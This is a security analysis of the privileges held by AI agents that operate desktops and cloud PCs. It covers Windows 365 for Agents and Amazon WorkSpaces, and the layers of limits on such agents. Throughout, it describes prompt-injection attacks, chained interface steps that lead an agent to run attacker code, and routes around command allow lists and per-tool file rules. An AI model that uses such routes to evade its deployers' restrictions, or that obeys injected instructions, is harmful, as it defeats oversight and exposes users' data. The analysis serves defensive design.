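# Privileges granted to AI agents that operate graphical desktops and cloud computers

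## The four kinds of control an agent can hold, and what limits them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, observing a computer and acting on it through commands or the interface a person would use. It usually works in graphical programs that lack a convenient interface for other software, such as accounting packages, claims systems and old mainframe terminals. A privilege is anything the agent is technically able to do on a machine, whether or not anyone has told it to. Privileges come in four kinds. Input control lets the agent move and click the mouse and press keys. Screen capture lets it take images of the screen or of one window. Semantic interface inspection lets it read the names, roles, values and positions of buttons, fields and menus as structured data instead of as pixels. Command execution lets it run shell commands or program code on the machine.

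The technology has been a public product for about two years. In October 2024 Anthropic opened a beta in which developers could have the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on full operating systems, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). People generally score 70 to 75%, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. On January 23, 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own remote browser (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that the model behind it scored 38.1% on OSWorld. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. In 2026 the big cloud providers began renting out cloud PCs for agents, which are virtual machines with full desktops that agents reach over the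 network. AWS announced a preview on May 5 (*Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)*, 2026), Microsoft made Windows 365 for Agents generally available in the week of June 1 (Microsoft, 2026), and AWS announced general availability on June 30 (*Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, 2026).

### The loop

The model itself never touches the computer. In the setup that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes (as of November 18, 2026), the developer's own program sits between the two, and the cycle runs like this:

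1. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, which are the actions the model may request.
2. The model answers with one or more requests. A request is only structured text: the action `left_click` with the coordinate [512, 742], for instance, or `screenshot` with no details at all.
3. The program performs each request on the machine, in order, and collects what comes back: an image for a screenshot, a plain "OK" for a click.
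4. The program returns these results to the model, which either requests more actions or writes a final answer. A final answer ends the loop.

The cycle in OpenAI's *Computer use* (as of June 4, 2026) is nearly the same, with nine types of action where Anthropic has 17.

The outside program controls the mouse, keyboard and screen, and the model can use them only by sending requests to that program. That makes the program the first place where anyone can refuse an action. Both companies' models can now send several actions together (click, type, take a screenshot), and one batch can complete a multistep job within a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to run that check before each action.

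The model sees the screen as a series of screenshots. In 2024, Anthropic compared this to a flipbook and noted that the model can miss a brief notification that appears between two screenshots.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) includes one more step in the cycle, in which the model combines the new observation with the task instructions, its memory and the history so far before choosing an action. The user's words and the words on a web page therefore end up in the same context, and the model has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts text or an image where the agent will read it, such as in a hidden banner or a tooltip, hoping the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. Jones and colleagues point out that an instruction in a screenshot arrives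 as pixels and so gets past filters that inspect only text.

Training agents not to follow instructions from their environment is harder because users often want them to follow such instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is told to summarize one issue in a bug tracker, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarizes both. Agents also have to adjust their behavior to a tool's documentation. These cases differ from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it moves the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's source.

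### What each kind reveals and changes

Input control reveals almost nothing to an agent. Of the mouse and keyboard actions on Anthropic's list, only the request for the cursor's position returns any information; the others return an acknowledgment. But the agent can change almost everything, because it can press any button that a person at that desk could press, in any program that accepts a click. An agent with input control alone can't see the screen, so it can work only until an unexpected dialog box opens.

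Screen capture changes nothing, but it reveals whatever any program is showing, including programs that have no part in the task. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay from December 2025, mentions that an agent can pick up user names, license numbers, private messages and notifications this way. Screen capture misses everything that isn't on the display, such as a minimized window, the rest of a long table, or the contents of a file shown only as an icon.

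Semantic inspection usually works through the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen elements that operating systems and browsers produce for screen readers (software that reads an interface aloud to blind users). In Anthropic's *Browser use tool* (as of October 28, 2026), the agent receives a web page as lines such as `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]` and `button "Search" [ref_4]`. It can ask for a click on ref_4 without locating the button in an image. The reference still works after a layout shift that would make a click at a fixed pixel coordinate miss, and reading the tree often costs less than sending a picture.

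The tree can contain more than the screen does, since one setting also returns elements outside the visible part of the page. It can also contain much less, because canvas drawings, embedded video and remote-desktop surfaces often have no useful entry in it, according to Anthropic. An agent on a laptop that views a cloud PC through a remote-desktop window will therefore probably get little besides pixels. Semantic inspection would require something to read the tree inside the cloud PC. Inspection itself only reads, but the accessibility interfaces of operating systems generally also let software press a button or fill a field, and Anthropic's browser tool has an action that sets a form field's value without typing.

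Command execution needs no screen. A shell command can read and write files, start programs and send data over the network, within the permissions of the account that runs it. OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts when a job involves loops, conditions or close inspection of a page's structure. Commands cannot operate programs whose functions are available only through a graphical window. A person watching the desktop also sees little of what the commands do.

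Take a small job: export this month's report from an accounting program and save it to a folder named Reports.

| Control the agent holds | How the job goes | What someone has to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Input control only | The agent presses a fixed series of shortcuts, types the folder path and hits Enter. It can't tell whether a file appeared. | Mouse and keyboard on a desktop where the program is already open; an account that can write to Reports |
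| Screen capture only | The agent reads the figures on display and repeats them to the user. No file appears. | Images of the program's window, or of the whole screen |
| Input control and screen capture | The agent finds the Export menu in a picture, clicks it, types the path and checks the result in another picture. | Both of the above |
| Semantic inspection only | The agent learns that an Export button exists and is active, and perhaps reads the figures as text. No file appears. | Read access to the program's accessibility tree |
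| Semantic inspection plus actions on elements | The agent presses Export by reference, sets the file name directly and reads the confirmation. | Read and act access to the program's interface; an account that can write to Reports |
| Command execution | If the program has a command-line export, one line does the job. If not, the agent can copy the raw data but has to rebuild the report from it. | A shell under an account that can read the books and write to Reports |

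Input control paired with screen capture is the classic form of computer use, and the one Anthropic and OpenAI started with. It is slow, but unlike the other kinds of control, it works on nearly any program.

### How one kind leads to another

An agent with input control may be able to run commands even if the developer leaves out the command tool. If it can bring a terminal window to the front, it can use `type` and then the Enter key to run commands under the same account. Anthropic lists bash, a common shell, as a separate tool, so leaving it out removes only the direct way to run commands. According to the description that came with the first version of the input-control tool, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in October 2024, Claude had no access to a terminal. That statement was only part of the prompt and would not have blocked Claude from clicking a terminal icon on the desktop.

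The agent may not need a terminal either. Jones and colleagues describe how an agent can end up running an attacker's code through ordinary interface steps, such as downloading a script, writing it to disk, opening the browser's developer console, creating a desktop file, and changing which program opens a given type of file. Each step looks harmless, and none requires a forbidden tool. They mainly tested OpenAI's Operator. They report similar behavior in several other agents but give no details, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how widely the finding applies. The models have also changed since July 2025, but whether these steps are possible depends more on the desktop than on the model, and desktops still allow all of them. The RedTeamCUA experiments measure how often an attacker can get an agent to follow this route.

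Screen capture similarly gives an agent more access when combined with input control. Screen capture alone shows only what is on display, but an agent that also controls the mouse and keyboard can open a folder, scroll through a document or paste the clipboard into an empty window to look at it. With both privileges, the agent can read most of what the account can open.

Command execution can in turn supply the remaining kinds of control. OpenAI names PyAutoGUI as a suitable library for agents that work by running code. This Python package moves the mouse, presses keys and takes screenshots. The script has to run inside the graphical session, and some operating systems require permission first, but the agent doesn't need a separate mouse tool. The four kinds are separate privileges only if the agent can't reach terminals, developer consoles or automation libraries.

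### Ambient authority and least privilege

The export job needs one program and one folder, but the agent's account can probably open much more, such as the payroll directory, a shared drive or a browser with a live email login. This is ambient authority, the access a program has because of the account or machine it runs on, without anyone granting it for the task. Jones and colleagues name it as one of the root causes of the chained attacks. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* notes that an agent on a personal machine generally inherits everything its user can do, access that people rarely give even to other people they trust. Some of this access is easy to overlook. OpenAI advises developers to start the agent's browser with no environment variables, the settings a program receives from whatever launched it. Those settings often include access keys.

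The classic remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task requires. This is manageable for ordinary software. An Android app does a fixed set of things, its developer picks permissions from a list, and a reviewer can compare those permissions with the code. An agent has no fixed program to review. Christodorescu and colleagues work through the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", GitLab being a site where programmers track their work. The right permissions would let the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. So the permissions have to change with each request, and software has to predict them, possibly after the agent has read text from a stranger.

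Christodorescu and colleagues call such rules brittle when they refer to clicks and keystrokes, because a click at one coordinate can be trivial or ruinous depending on which button is there. They point to ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests leaving the browser. A request shows what is about to happen, whatever clicks produced it. A desktop accounting program that writes to a local disk sends no such request, so this solution doesn't work for the export job.

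### The layers of limits, from weakest to strongest

A layer's strength depends mostly on how little it relies on the model behaving well. A security boundary is a separation that the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the network enforces regardless of what the agent decides. User accounts, sessions, virtual machines and network rules can be security boundaries if set up properly, but training, tool lists and app approvals are not.

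Training is the weakest limit because its guarantees are statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical gatekeeper that refuses correctly 99% of the time, which an attacker can defeat by searching for inputs in the remaining 1%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator had recognized all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal test. That is a good rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will catch every injection. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist injections and added classifiers that scan screenshots for them, but as of November 2026 it still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in content that conflict with the user's instructions. Written prohibitions belong to this layer too. Jones and colleagues treat "do not use terminal" as a soft constraint that an attacker can easily reframe.

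A tool list is firmer, since ordinary code can enforce it. Anthropic lets developers switch off any of the 17 actions individually, and its browser tool can't run JavaScript or upload files until the developer enables those actions. If the model requests an action that isn't available, the developer's program should return an error. For the browser tool, that program also has to check what the model passes to each action, because the model is told the limits but Anthropic's servers don't enforce them. A tool list also controls actions and not their effects. For example, the single entry `type` covers entering text in both a spreadsheet and a terminal.

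Many agents get their tool list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools that a server offers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). After an opening handshake, the agent's side sends `tools/list` to find the available tools and `tools/call` to use one. On a Windows 365 cloud PC, a single MCP address covers all four kinds of control, according to Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*. MCP standardizes how an agent finds and calls tools, but whoever runs the server is responsible for deciding which tools it should offer. That responsibility appears to have grown, since SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the version of July 28, 2026 as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

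App approvals ask a person which programs the agent may see or operate, or whether it may take a particular step. Under OpenAI's advice of June 2026, the user should take over for the last step of a password change, and the agent should ask immediately before it deletes data, installs newly downloaded software, sends a message or confirms a payment. Clear permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site that the user named or for uploading a file. How much approvals protect the user depends on what stops the agent. If the model has to notice that a step is risky and then ask, the protection comes only from its training, and Jones and colleagues found that agents could mistake a risky step for a harmless one and fail to ask.

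An approval that the operating system enforces is more reliable, but the vendor may still not treat it as a security boundary. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in October 2024, list the separations that the company commits to repairing when someone breaks them. The list excludes User Account Control (the prompt that asks for an administrator's consent) and AppLocker (which blocks unauthorized programs). Microsoft classes both as defense in depth, meaning that they are useful but have known limits, and by default it does not fix flaws in them through security updates.

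Microsoft does count the user account as a security boundary, so one user cannot read or alter another's data without authorization. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* bases its whole proposal on this boundary. It would give each agent its own account and home directory, no administrator rights, and explicit access to any other folder a task requires. For the export job, the agent's account could open the accounting program and write to Reports. The agent would still have ambient authority, but only within that account's permissions. Administrator rights would undo most of the benefit, because an administrator can turn off security features.

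A session is one login to the operating system, with its own desktop, clipboard and running programs. Microsoft also counts the separation between different users' sessions as a boundary. Roughly, accounts protect files, while sessions protect the screen, the mouse and the clipboard. A program running under a second account on the same desktop may still be able to capture that desktop, and two sessions under one account share all of that account's files. A separate session therefore protects more than a separate account only if the session also has its own account.

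A virtual machine gives the agent a whole separate computer in software. Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a container with minimal privileges, but the two are not equivalent, because containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with their host. Microsoft says that ordinary Windows Server containers are not meant for hostile tenants, for whom it recommends isolation through its hypervisor. Neither a virtual machine nor a container limits what the agent can do through accounts that are logged in inside it. An agent on a perfectly sealed cloud PC can still pay an invoice if it has an open session in the company's accounting system.

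Network rules apply to everything on the machine, whether a click or a script started it. OpenAI advises allowing only listed domains and blocking everything else. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes sending all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that checks each destination, port and protocol. Windows has no such boundary by default. The network boundary Microsoft defines covers access from outside, so whoever deploys the agent has to write the outbound rules. Those rules should be enforced outside the agent's machine, where an agent that has gained administrator rights can't switch them off. Even then, they don't restrict what an allowed destination is used for. If the agent needs the mail server to send a report, an injected instruction can use the same server to send out a ledger.

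## Windows 365 for Agents: all four kinds of control on one cloud PC

Windows 365 for Agents rents out Windows desktops in Microsoft's cloud for AI agents to operate. An agent connected to one of these machines has input control, screen capture, semantic inspection and command execution. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents MCP server reference* (as of June 2026) lists 62 tools and describes them together as "full operational control" of the cloud PC. Microsoft restricts some of the tools, most visibly by permitting only a short list of shell commands. These restrictions protect a customer less than the account the agent signs in with, the reset after each session, and any network rules the customer adds.

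Microsoft described the design in January 2026, opened a preview to US customers in May and released the service generally in June. The tools changed little between May and June. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents MCP server reference (preview)*, from May, lists 54 tools. By June, Microsoft had added eight more, all for the browser, which let an agent, for example, set cookies, attach files to upload forms and run several browser steps in one request. The limits on shell commands and Python code stayed the same. Since the June release, administrators can also block agents whose cloud PC doesn't comply with the company's security policy.

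According to Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (November 17, 2026), a preview now lets agents use applications on a company's own premises. Customers can also apply for a private preview of persistent cloud PCs, which are relevant to the reset. Several Microsoft products run on Windows 365 for Agents, including Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. Other companies can also build on it.

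### Who does what

An administrator creates a pool of cloud PCs in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's devices. According to Microsoft's setup instructions (June 2026), the administrator chooses a billing plan, a number of machines between 1 and 200, a geography, the agents that may use the pool, a disk image and a language. The image probably affects the agent's privileges most, because it determines which programs are on the machine. No step lets the administrator remove a tool, such as the one that runs Python, or list the websites that the machines may visit. Amazon's competing service has a separate switch for each capability, but on Windows 365 for Agents the administrator has to restrict the agent indirectly, through the image, device policies, the agent's account and network filtering.

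The administrator's part ends there. A partner application, meaning the program that hosts the agent, then requests machines as it needs them. Microsoft's API overview (June 2026) describes a session that runs like this:

1. The partner application checks out a machine. Within about 30 seconds the service reserves one and returns a session identifier and two addresses, one for the agent's tools and one for screen sharing.
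2. The agent connects to the first address and asks which tools exist. From then on, a relay carries each of its requests to a client program inside the virtual machine, which performs them, according to Microsoft's description of the architecture (May 2026).
3. The agent works for anything from seconds to hours, and no other session uses the machine in that time. If 30 minutes pass without a request, the service ends the session.
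4. The partner application checks the machine back in. The service resets it and returns it to the pool, or replaces it if it failed a health check during the session.

The 30-minute rule ends forgotten sessions, but it doesn't limit how long an agent can work, because any request restarts the clock. Microsoft recommends requesting the screen size as a lightweight way to keep a session open.

At check-out, the partner application also determines whose identity the session carries. Identities come from Entra, the Microsoft service that manages a company's logins. Microsoft offers three kinds of session:

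- **Human user.** This is the default, an ordinary interactive session under an Entra account.
- **Agentic.** The application presents a token that identifies the particular agent, together with the ID of that agent's own user account.
- **Local.** The session runs under a system account and has no Entra user.

These options fit poorly with Microsoft's description of agent identity from the same month, in which the company states that agents never reuse or impersonate a person's credentials and that only authorized agent identities can start sessions. The two documents may describe different routes into the service, since some products let a person steer a cloud PC through a chat. But an application has to request a separate agent account, and in June this also required contacting Microsoft. If an application keeps the default and supplies an employee's ID, the agent presumably gets whatever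 access that employee has. Microsoft also doesn't explain how much access the local session's system account has. If this is the built-in Windows account called SYSTEM, which has nearly unrestricted control of the machine, the agent could change almost anything on the cloud PC.

A person can supervise the agent if the partner application supports it. Microsoft supplies a component that shows live video of the desktop inside the application's web page. In view-only mode, the person can only watch. In interactive mode, they can take over the mouse and keyboard and release them later. Whoever requested control most recently always gets it, so a supervisor never has to wait for permission, but a second supervisor can immediately take control from the first.

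Microsoft's January blog post *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) lists complex decisions and entering credentials as reasons for a person to take over from the agent. In its preview documentation from May, Microsoft promised that a takeover would not disrupt the agent's own connection, and it mentioned no pause in the agent's requests. The agent may therefore still be able to take screenshots, read the clipboard or run code while the person types credentials. Password fields usually show dots, but a recovery code or an open inbox would be readable in a screenshot. Once the person hands back control, the agent is also logged in to the account. Even if it never saw the password, it can probably do most of what the person could do on that site until the login expires.

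Supervision is optional in any case. Microsoft also supports unattended execution, in which the agent works without any human involvement.

### What the tools reach

Most of the 62 tools belong to one of the four kinds of control. A few that handle the clipboard, windows and processes don't fit neatly into any of them.

| Kind of control | What the agent can request | Limits Microsoft documents (June 2026) |
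|---|---|---|
| Input control | Move, click, drag, scroll, type text, press key combinations | 20 scroll notches per request; mouse actions stop near screen corners |
| Screen capture | Image of the whole screen, a region or the browser page; text recognition | Zoomed region of at most 1,920 by 1,080 pixels |
| Semantic inspection | Accessibility tree of a Windows program or a web page; search for an element; page text and source | 2,000 elements per request for Windows programs; 512 KB of page text or source |
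| Command execution | Shell commands, Python code, JavaScript in a web page | 17 shell commands; 30 seconds; for Python, 512 MB of memory and 262,144 characters of code |
| Other | Read and write the clipboard; arrange and close windows; start programs; list and end processes | Critical processes protected; programs start only from allowed folders |

The list may not be complete for every machine, because in January Microsoft also mentioned running other MCP servers locally on the cloud PC, and those would add their own tools.

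Microsoft documents no rule about what the agent may type or where in a program it may click. The agent can press key combinations that switch between programs, open menus or save files. A safety stop cancels mouse actions when the cursor comes within five pixels of a screen corner, but Microsoft mentions no equivalent for the keyboard.

Screen capture covers the whole desktop. The agent can choose to capture a smaller region, which saves data but doesn't limit what it can see. The text-recognition tool returns the words it finds anywhere on the screen, each with a position and a confidence score, so the agent can read text even in programs that have no useful accessibility tree. This broad visibility is less worrying on a cloud PC than on someone's laptop, because a freshly reset desktop has no private messages on it and the agent opened most of what appears later.

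The clipboard tools don't need a window. The agent can read the clipboard as text or as an image and replace its contents with text. If a supervisor copies a password during a takeover and leaves it on the clipboard, the agent can read it.

Microsoft limits what the agent can do with the tools for programs and processes. The agent can't close the windows of critical system processes, and it can start programs only from certain folders, which Microsoft doesn't name. To end a process, it must supply both the process ID and the start time. Windows reuses process IDs, so the start time keeps the agent from accidentally ending an unrelated program that has since received the same ID. This check doesn't stop the agent from ending a program that an attacker has persuaded it to target.

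For ordinary Windows programs, semantic inspection works through UI Automation, the Windows interface that supplies the accessibility tree. One tool returns the tree of the window in front. Another searches for an element by name or role, and the agent can direct it at a different window. The agent can therefore probably read parts of a window that other windows cover, which a screenshot would miss. Because the tools run inside the cloud PC, the agent isn't limited to pixels, as it would be if it viewed the remote desktop from outside.

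Both UI Automation tools are read-only. To press a button, the agent sends an ordinary click to the coordinates that the search returned. For the monthly export from the accounting program, the agent could bring the program to the front, search for an element named Export, click at its position, type the path of the Reports folder and take a screenshot. It could then run `dir` on the folder to check that the file is there. This job uses all four kinds of control. Input control and screen capture would have been enough, but Microsoft documents no way to grant the agent only those two.

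The browser tools are more powerful, but most work only in Microsoft Edge. In Chrome or Firefox, the agent has to rely on the general desktop tools. In Edge, it can fill in a whole form with one request and identify page elements by their place in the page's code or by references from the page's accessibility tree. Clicking by reference, unlike clicking at a coordinate, includes a check that no other element covers the target.

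The agent can also run JavaScript in the page. A script can read the page's contents and usually act on the site as the logged-in user, so restricting which buttons the agent may click would do little to limit it if it could still run JavaScript. Anthropic's browser tool can also run JavaScript, but this is off until the developer enables it, and Microsoft documents no similar setting.

Microsoft handles cookies more carefully, always hiding their values when the agent asks for a list. A cookie often gives temporary access to a logged-in account. The agent still sees the names and domains, and it can add or overwrite cookies. JavaScript may also still be able to read the values, since it can ordinarily read any cookie that the site hasn't blocked scripts from reading.

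The file limits have a similar weakness. The upload tool accepts files only from the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop and temporary folders, and the PDF tool saves web pages only under the user's profile or in the temporary folder. But each rule covers a single tool, and the permitted shell commands include `copy` and `move`, so the agent could copy a file from elsewhere into an allowed folder and then upload it. The upload rule keeps the agent from choosing a file in another folder by mistake, but it can't be relied on to prevent files in those folders from being uploaded.

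One of the tools added by June, `mcp_browser_execute_batch`, runs a series of browser steps, including JavaScript, in a single request and stops at the first failure. A partner application that approves requests by name would receive only one call to approve for the whole series. To approve each step, it has to check the batch's contents.

### What the command allow list achieves

The shell tool accepts 17 commands. Nine of them find, read or rearrange files and folders (`dir`, `where`, `findstr`, `type`, `mkdir`, `copy`, `robocopy`, `move` and `del`), and `notepad` opens a text editor. The other seven are programming tools: `python`, `node`, `dotnet`, `cargo`, `npm`, `pip` and `git`. Microsoft also blocks certain patterns within commands. It doesn't explain each block, but the likely purposes are fairly clear.

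| Blocked pattern | What the block probably prevents |
|---|---|
| Pipe, semicolon, ampersand, angle brackets | Attaching a second command to a permitted one, or redirecting output into a file |
| Environment variables such as `%VAR%` | Inserting a stored value, so that the command that runs differs from the one the filter checked |
| `python -c` and `node -e` | Writing program code inside the command itself |
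| Programs named with a folder path | Running a different program that happens to have a permitted name |
| `git config --global` and `npm -g` | Changing settings or installing packages for all of the user's projects |
| `rm -rf`, `sudo`, disk and system commands | Mass deletion, gaining administrator rights, damage to the system |

Under the rules, a line that passes the filter should contain one command from the list and run as written. This helps prevent accidents, since an agent that has misunderstood its task can't wipe a disk with one line. It also makes a log of commands easier to review.

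The list is a weak defense against an attacker. The seven programmers' tools are for fetching, building or running other programs. `python` and `node` are interpreters that run any program file they are given. `dotnet` and `cargo` build source code and run the result. `npm` and `pip` install packages written by strangers, which can run their own code during installation. `git` downloads source code. The filter can check that a line begins with `python`, but this doesn't show what the Python program does.

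An attacker can run arbitrary programs without bypassing the shell filter, because Microsoft documents other ways to run them. The separate Python tool accepts up to 262,144 characters of code, and Microsoft recommends it "for arbitrary computation". When the filter rejects inline code, Microsoft advises using the Python tool or writing the code to a file first. It also recommends Python for processing a command's output, since the filter blocks pipes.

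An agent can also run commands by typing into a terminal window, if the image and the device policies leave one available. Microsoft describes the allow list only as a check on its shell tool.

The sandbox determines what the Python code can do. The term normally means an enclosed environment that keeps a program from freely reaching the rest of the machine. Microsoft documents two limits on this sandbox, 512 MB of memory and 30 seconds per call. These limit the computing resources a program uses but don't restrict what it can read, change or send. For longer jobs, Microsoft suggests starting a background process from Python and checking on it later, so work can continue past the 30-second limit.

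The reference leaves out the facts that a security reviewer would want most:

- which folders the code can read and write
- whether it can open network connections, and to which destinations
- whether it runs under the agent's account or a more restricted one
- whether it can reach the graphical desktop, and so control the mouse without the mouse tool
- whether the memory limit still applies to background processes.

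In Microsoft's examples, the agent reads a file with the shell command `type` and a full path on the C drive. It writes one with Python's ordinary file functions, then runs `dir` in the shell to verify the result, so Python and the shell appear to share at least part of a disk. Another example runs `git pull` and `npm install`, which normally need a network connection, so the shell seems to have network access. The shell can also run Python files. The cautious assumption is that the agent's code can reach whatever the session's account and the machine's network allow. Microsoft may enforce more restrictions than it documents, but customers can't count on any they haven't confirmed with the company or tested.

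In the preview documentation, Microsoft called the working phase of a session "safe by construction" and listed sandboxed execution and allowlisted commands among the reasons. The published details don't support that claim, because they describe a filter that catches mistakes and a sandbox with two resource limits.

### The boundaries around the code

If a prompt injection gets the agent to run an attacker's program, the virtual machine is the strongest barrier to that program. Each cloud PC is a separate virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and no other session shares it. The program could ruin the whole desktop without reaching an employee's laptop or another agent's machine. On a local PC, by contrast, even an agent in a separate session shares an operating system with the computer's owner.

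The agent's account protects the company's data by limiting what the agent can access. The virtual machine doesn't protect this data, because the agent is there to work on it. In an agentic session, the agent has its own Entra account, and administrators explicitly assign it access to each resource. For the export job, they could limit it to the accounting program and the Reports folder.

Microsoft has made the agent's account hard to steal. The account has no password, and Microsoft ties the tokens that prove the agent's identity to its cloud PC, according to preview documentation from May. An attacker who copies a token to another computer can't use it there. But a program already running on the cloud PC may not need to copy a token. Actions in the session run under the agent's identity with single sign-on, so one login opens all the applications and data the account may use. This is ambient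 authority again, on a smaller scale. An agent that reconciles invoices in the morning and prepares payroll in the afternoon has access to both all day, unless the company gives the two jobs separate accounts.

In June, Microsoft was still planning to let agents with cloud-only accounts use applications on a company's own premises. The November preview lets these accounts open older internal systems as well, so mistakes in assigning access could do more harm.

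Separate accounts also help investigators. Microsoft records the person and the agent under different identities, and an administrator can trace an action back to the request that started it. These records don't stop an action in progress. If the agent worked under an employee's own account, its actions would presumably be harder to distinguish from the employee's.

Entra can also apply Conditional Access, a set of rules that determine whether an account may connect. An administrator can require the agent to work from a machine that complies with company policy. Compliance covers only the state of the machine, such as its encryption and antivirus software, so an agent on a compliant cloud PC can still follow an attacker's instructions. Microsoft also evaluates risk signals during the session and can revoke access. This might catch a burst of strange behavior, but probably not a single email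 sent through the usual mail server.

Device policies can limit what the agent can use on the cloud PC. Intune manages every cloud PC from the start, and Windows and Edge enforce the policies that administrators set. An administrator could use them to block terminals and other programs that the task doesn't need. However, Microsoft doesn't consider AppLocker, one of its tools for blocking programs, a security boundary, and an account with administrator rights might undo the restrictions. Microsoft's security overview (June 2026) doesn't state whether agents have administrator rights. It states that Defender, the company's threat-detection software, "can" run on the cloud PC, so customers should check that it does.

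The customer also has to add network filtering. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents*, a post on the service's security, describes Global Secure Access, which can route the agent's internet traffic through filters for web addresses, content and known threats. If the customer uses neither this nor another filter, Microsoft documents no limit on where the machine can connect. The cloud PCs accept no incoming connections from the internet, which protects them from attackers who scan for open machines but doesn't stop an attacker's program already running inside from making an outgoing connection.

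The reset limits how long a compromise lasts. When a session ends, Microsoft destroys the session's credentials and tokens and returns the machine to the state the administrator provisioned. The next agent doesn't inherit a malicious package or a changed setting, unless the fault was already in the image. The reset can't undo anything outside the machine, such as a payment or a sent email. It also doesn't remove text that a hijacked agent wrote into a shared document, where the next agent may read it and follow the same instructions. And it happens only at the end of a session, which may be hours after the attack.

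Persistent cloud PCs could remove much of this protection. Microsoft intends them for autonomous agents that run long business processes, and didn't explain in its November announcement what, if anything, it would reset between tasks. If a machine keeps its files and programs, one successful injection could affect every later task on it. The customer would then depend more on the limits on the agent's account and on network filtering, both of which are only as strict as the customer makes them.

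## Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents: each capability switched on separately

Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents also rents out Windows desktops in the cloud. Microsoft's single server offers every agent the same tools, but on Amazon's service the customer's administrator decides separately whether agents may see the screen, use the mouse and keyboard, and call extra tools. The basic tools don't include one for running commands, but this gives the customer limited protection because many ordinary Windows programs can run code for anyone who can type into them.

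According to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs*, the customer supplies the agent and its model, and Amazon supplies the desktop and an MCP server for operating it. The May 2026 preview offered only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. At the general release in June, AWS added extra tools, a way to cut off an agent during a session, and desktops joined to a company's Windows domain.

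### What the administrator switches on

The desktops come in fleets, which are groups of virtual machines that start from the same disk image. An administrator links a fleet to a stack, a collection of settings that controls how agents connect and what they may do. In August 2026, AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* listed these main settings:

- Computer input lets agents click, type and scroll.
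- Computer vision lets agents take screenshots.
- MCP tool forwarding lets agents call other tools that the administrator has installed on the desktop.
- Screenshot storage keeps copies of the agent's screenshots in S3, Amazon's file storage service.
- User control mode determines whether a person can watch the agent live and stop it.
- Home folders and application settings persistence carry files and program settings over from one session to the next.

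AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* (July 2026) describes 14 basic tools for input and vision: ten for the mouse, three for the keyboard and one for screenshots. None of them reads the accessibility tree or the clipboard, so the agent works from pixels. AWS's May blog post, *Modernize your workflows*, suggested that crowded programs might benefit from a screen resolution higher than 1,280 by 720, but as of December 2026, AWS's *AgentAccessConfig* still offers only 1,280 by 720.

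An agent with only vision could read this month's figures from the accounting program only if the program were already on screen. Something else, such as a startup script, would have to display it, because only one agent can connect to a session at a time and the people watching can't use the mouse or keyboard.

The preview allowed administrators to enable input without vision, in which case the agent would have to work without seeing the screen. According to AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, from May, administrators had to enable either input or vision. By August, they could no longer enable input without vision. AWS gives no reason for the change. An individual agent may still be unable to see the screen, because its identity policy can allow typing but not screenshots.

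With both, the agent can do the whole export job. It can also open anything else the desktop's user can reach with a mouse and keyboard.

### Two locks on forwarded tools

Tool forwarding lets the agent call tools instead of doing everything through the screen. For example, it can call a tool to read a file rather than click through folders to find it. The administrator installs one or more MCP servers on the disk image and lists each server's name, the program that starts it and that program's arguments in a configuration file. Amazon's server then adds their tools to the agent's list under names such as `forwarded___weather___get_forecast`. Each call must finish within five seconds.

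The agent can call these tools only if two separate settings allow it:

1. The administrator has to switch on forwarding for the stack.
2. The agent's identity policy has to include an action called `CallForwardedTool`. This policy is part of Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that determines what each set of AWS credentials may do. The program that hosts the agent signs every request with such credentials.

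Neither setting overrides the other, so the team that manages the desktops can keep forwarding off even if a developer has given the agent a permissive policy. A company can also deny forwarded tools to one agent while another agent on the same stack uses them.

The single action `CallForwardedTool` covers all forwarded tools, however, so an agent that may call a tool for reading files may also call one for deleting files if both are on the desktop. To allow only reading, the administrator has to leave the deletion tool out of the configuration file or provide a different stack with a different image.

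AWS starts each forwarded tool's server under the session user's Windows account, so the tool can reach whatever that user can unless its own code restricts it. In one of Amazon's examples, the file tool's server starts with a Documents folder as its argument, which presumably confines the tool to that folder. But if the tool had a bug, Windows wouldn't stop it from reading other folders the user can open.

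The servers also inherit the session's environment variables, including any access keys stored there. The configuration file has no field for changing these variables, so an administrator can't use it to hide a key from one tool.

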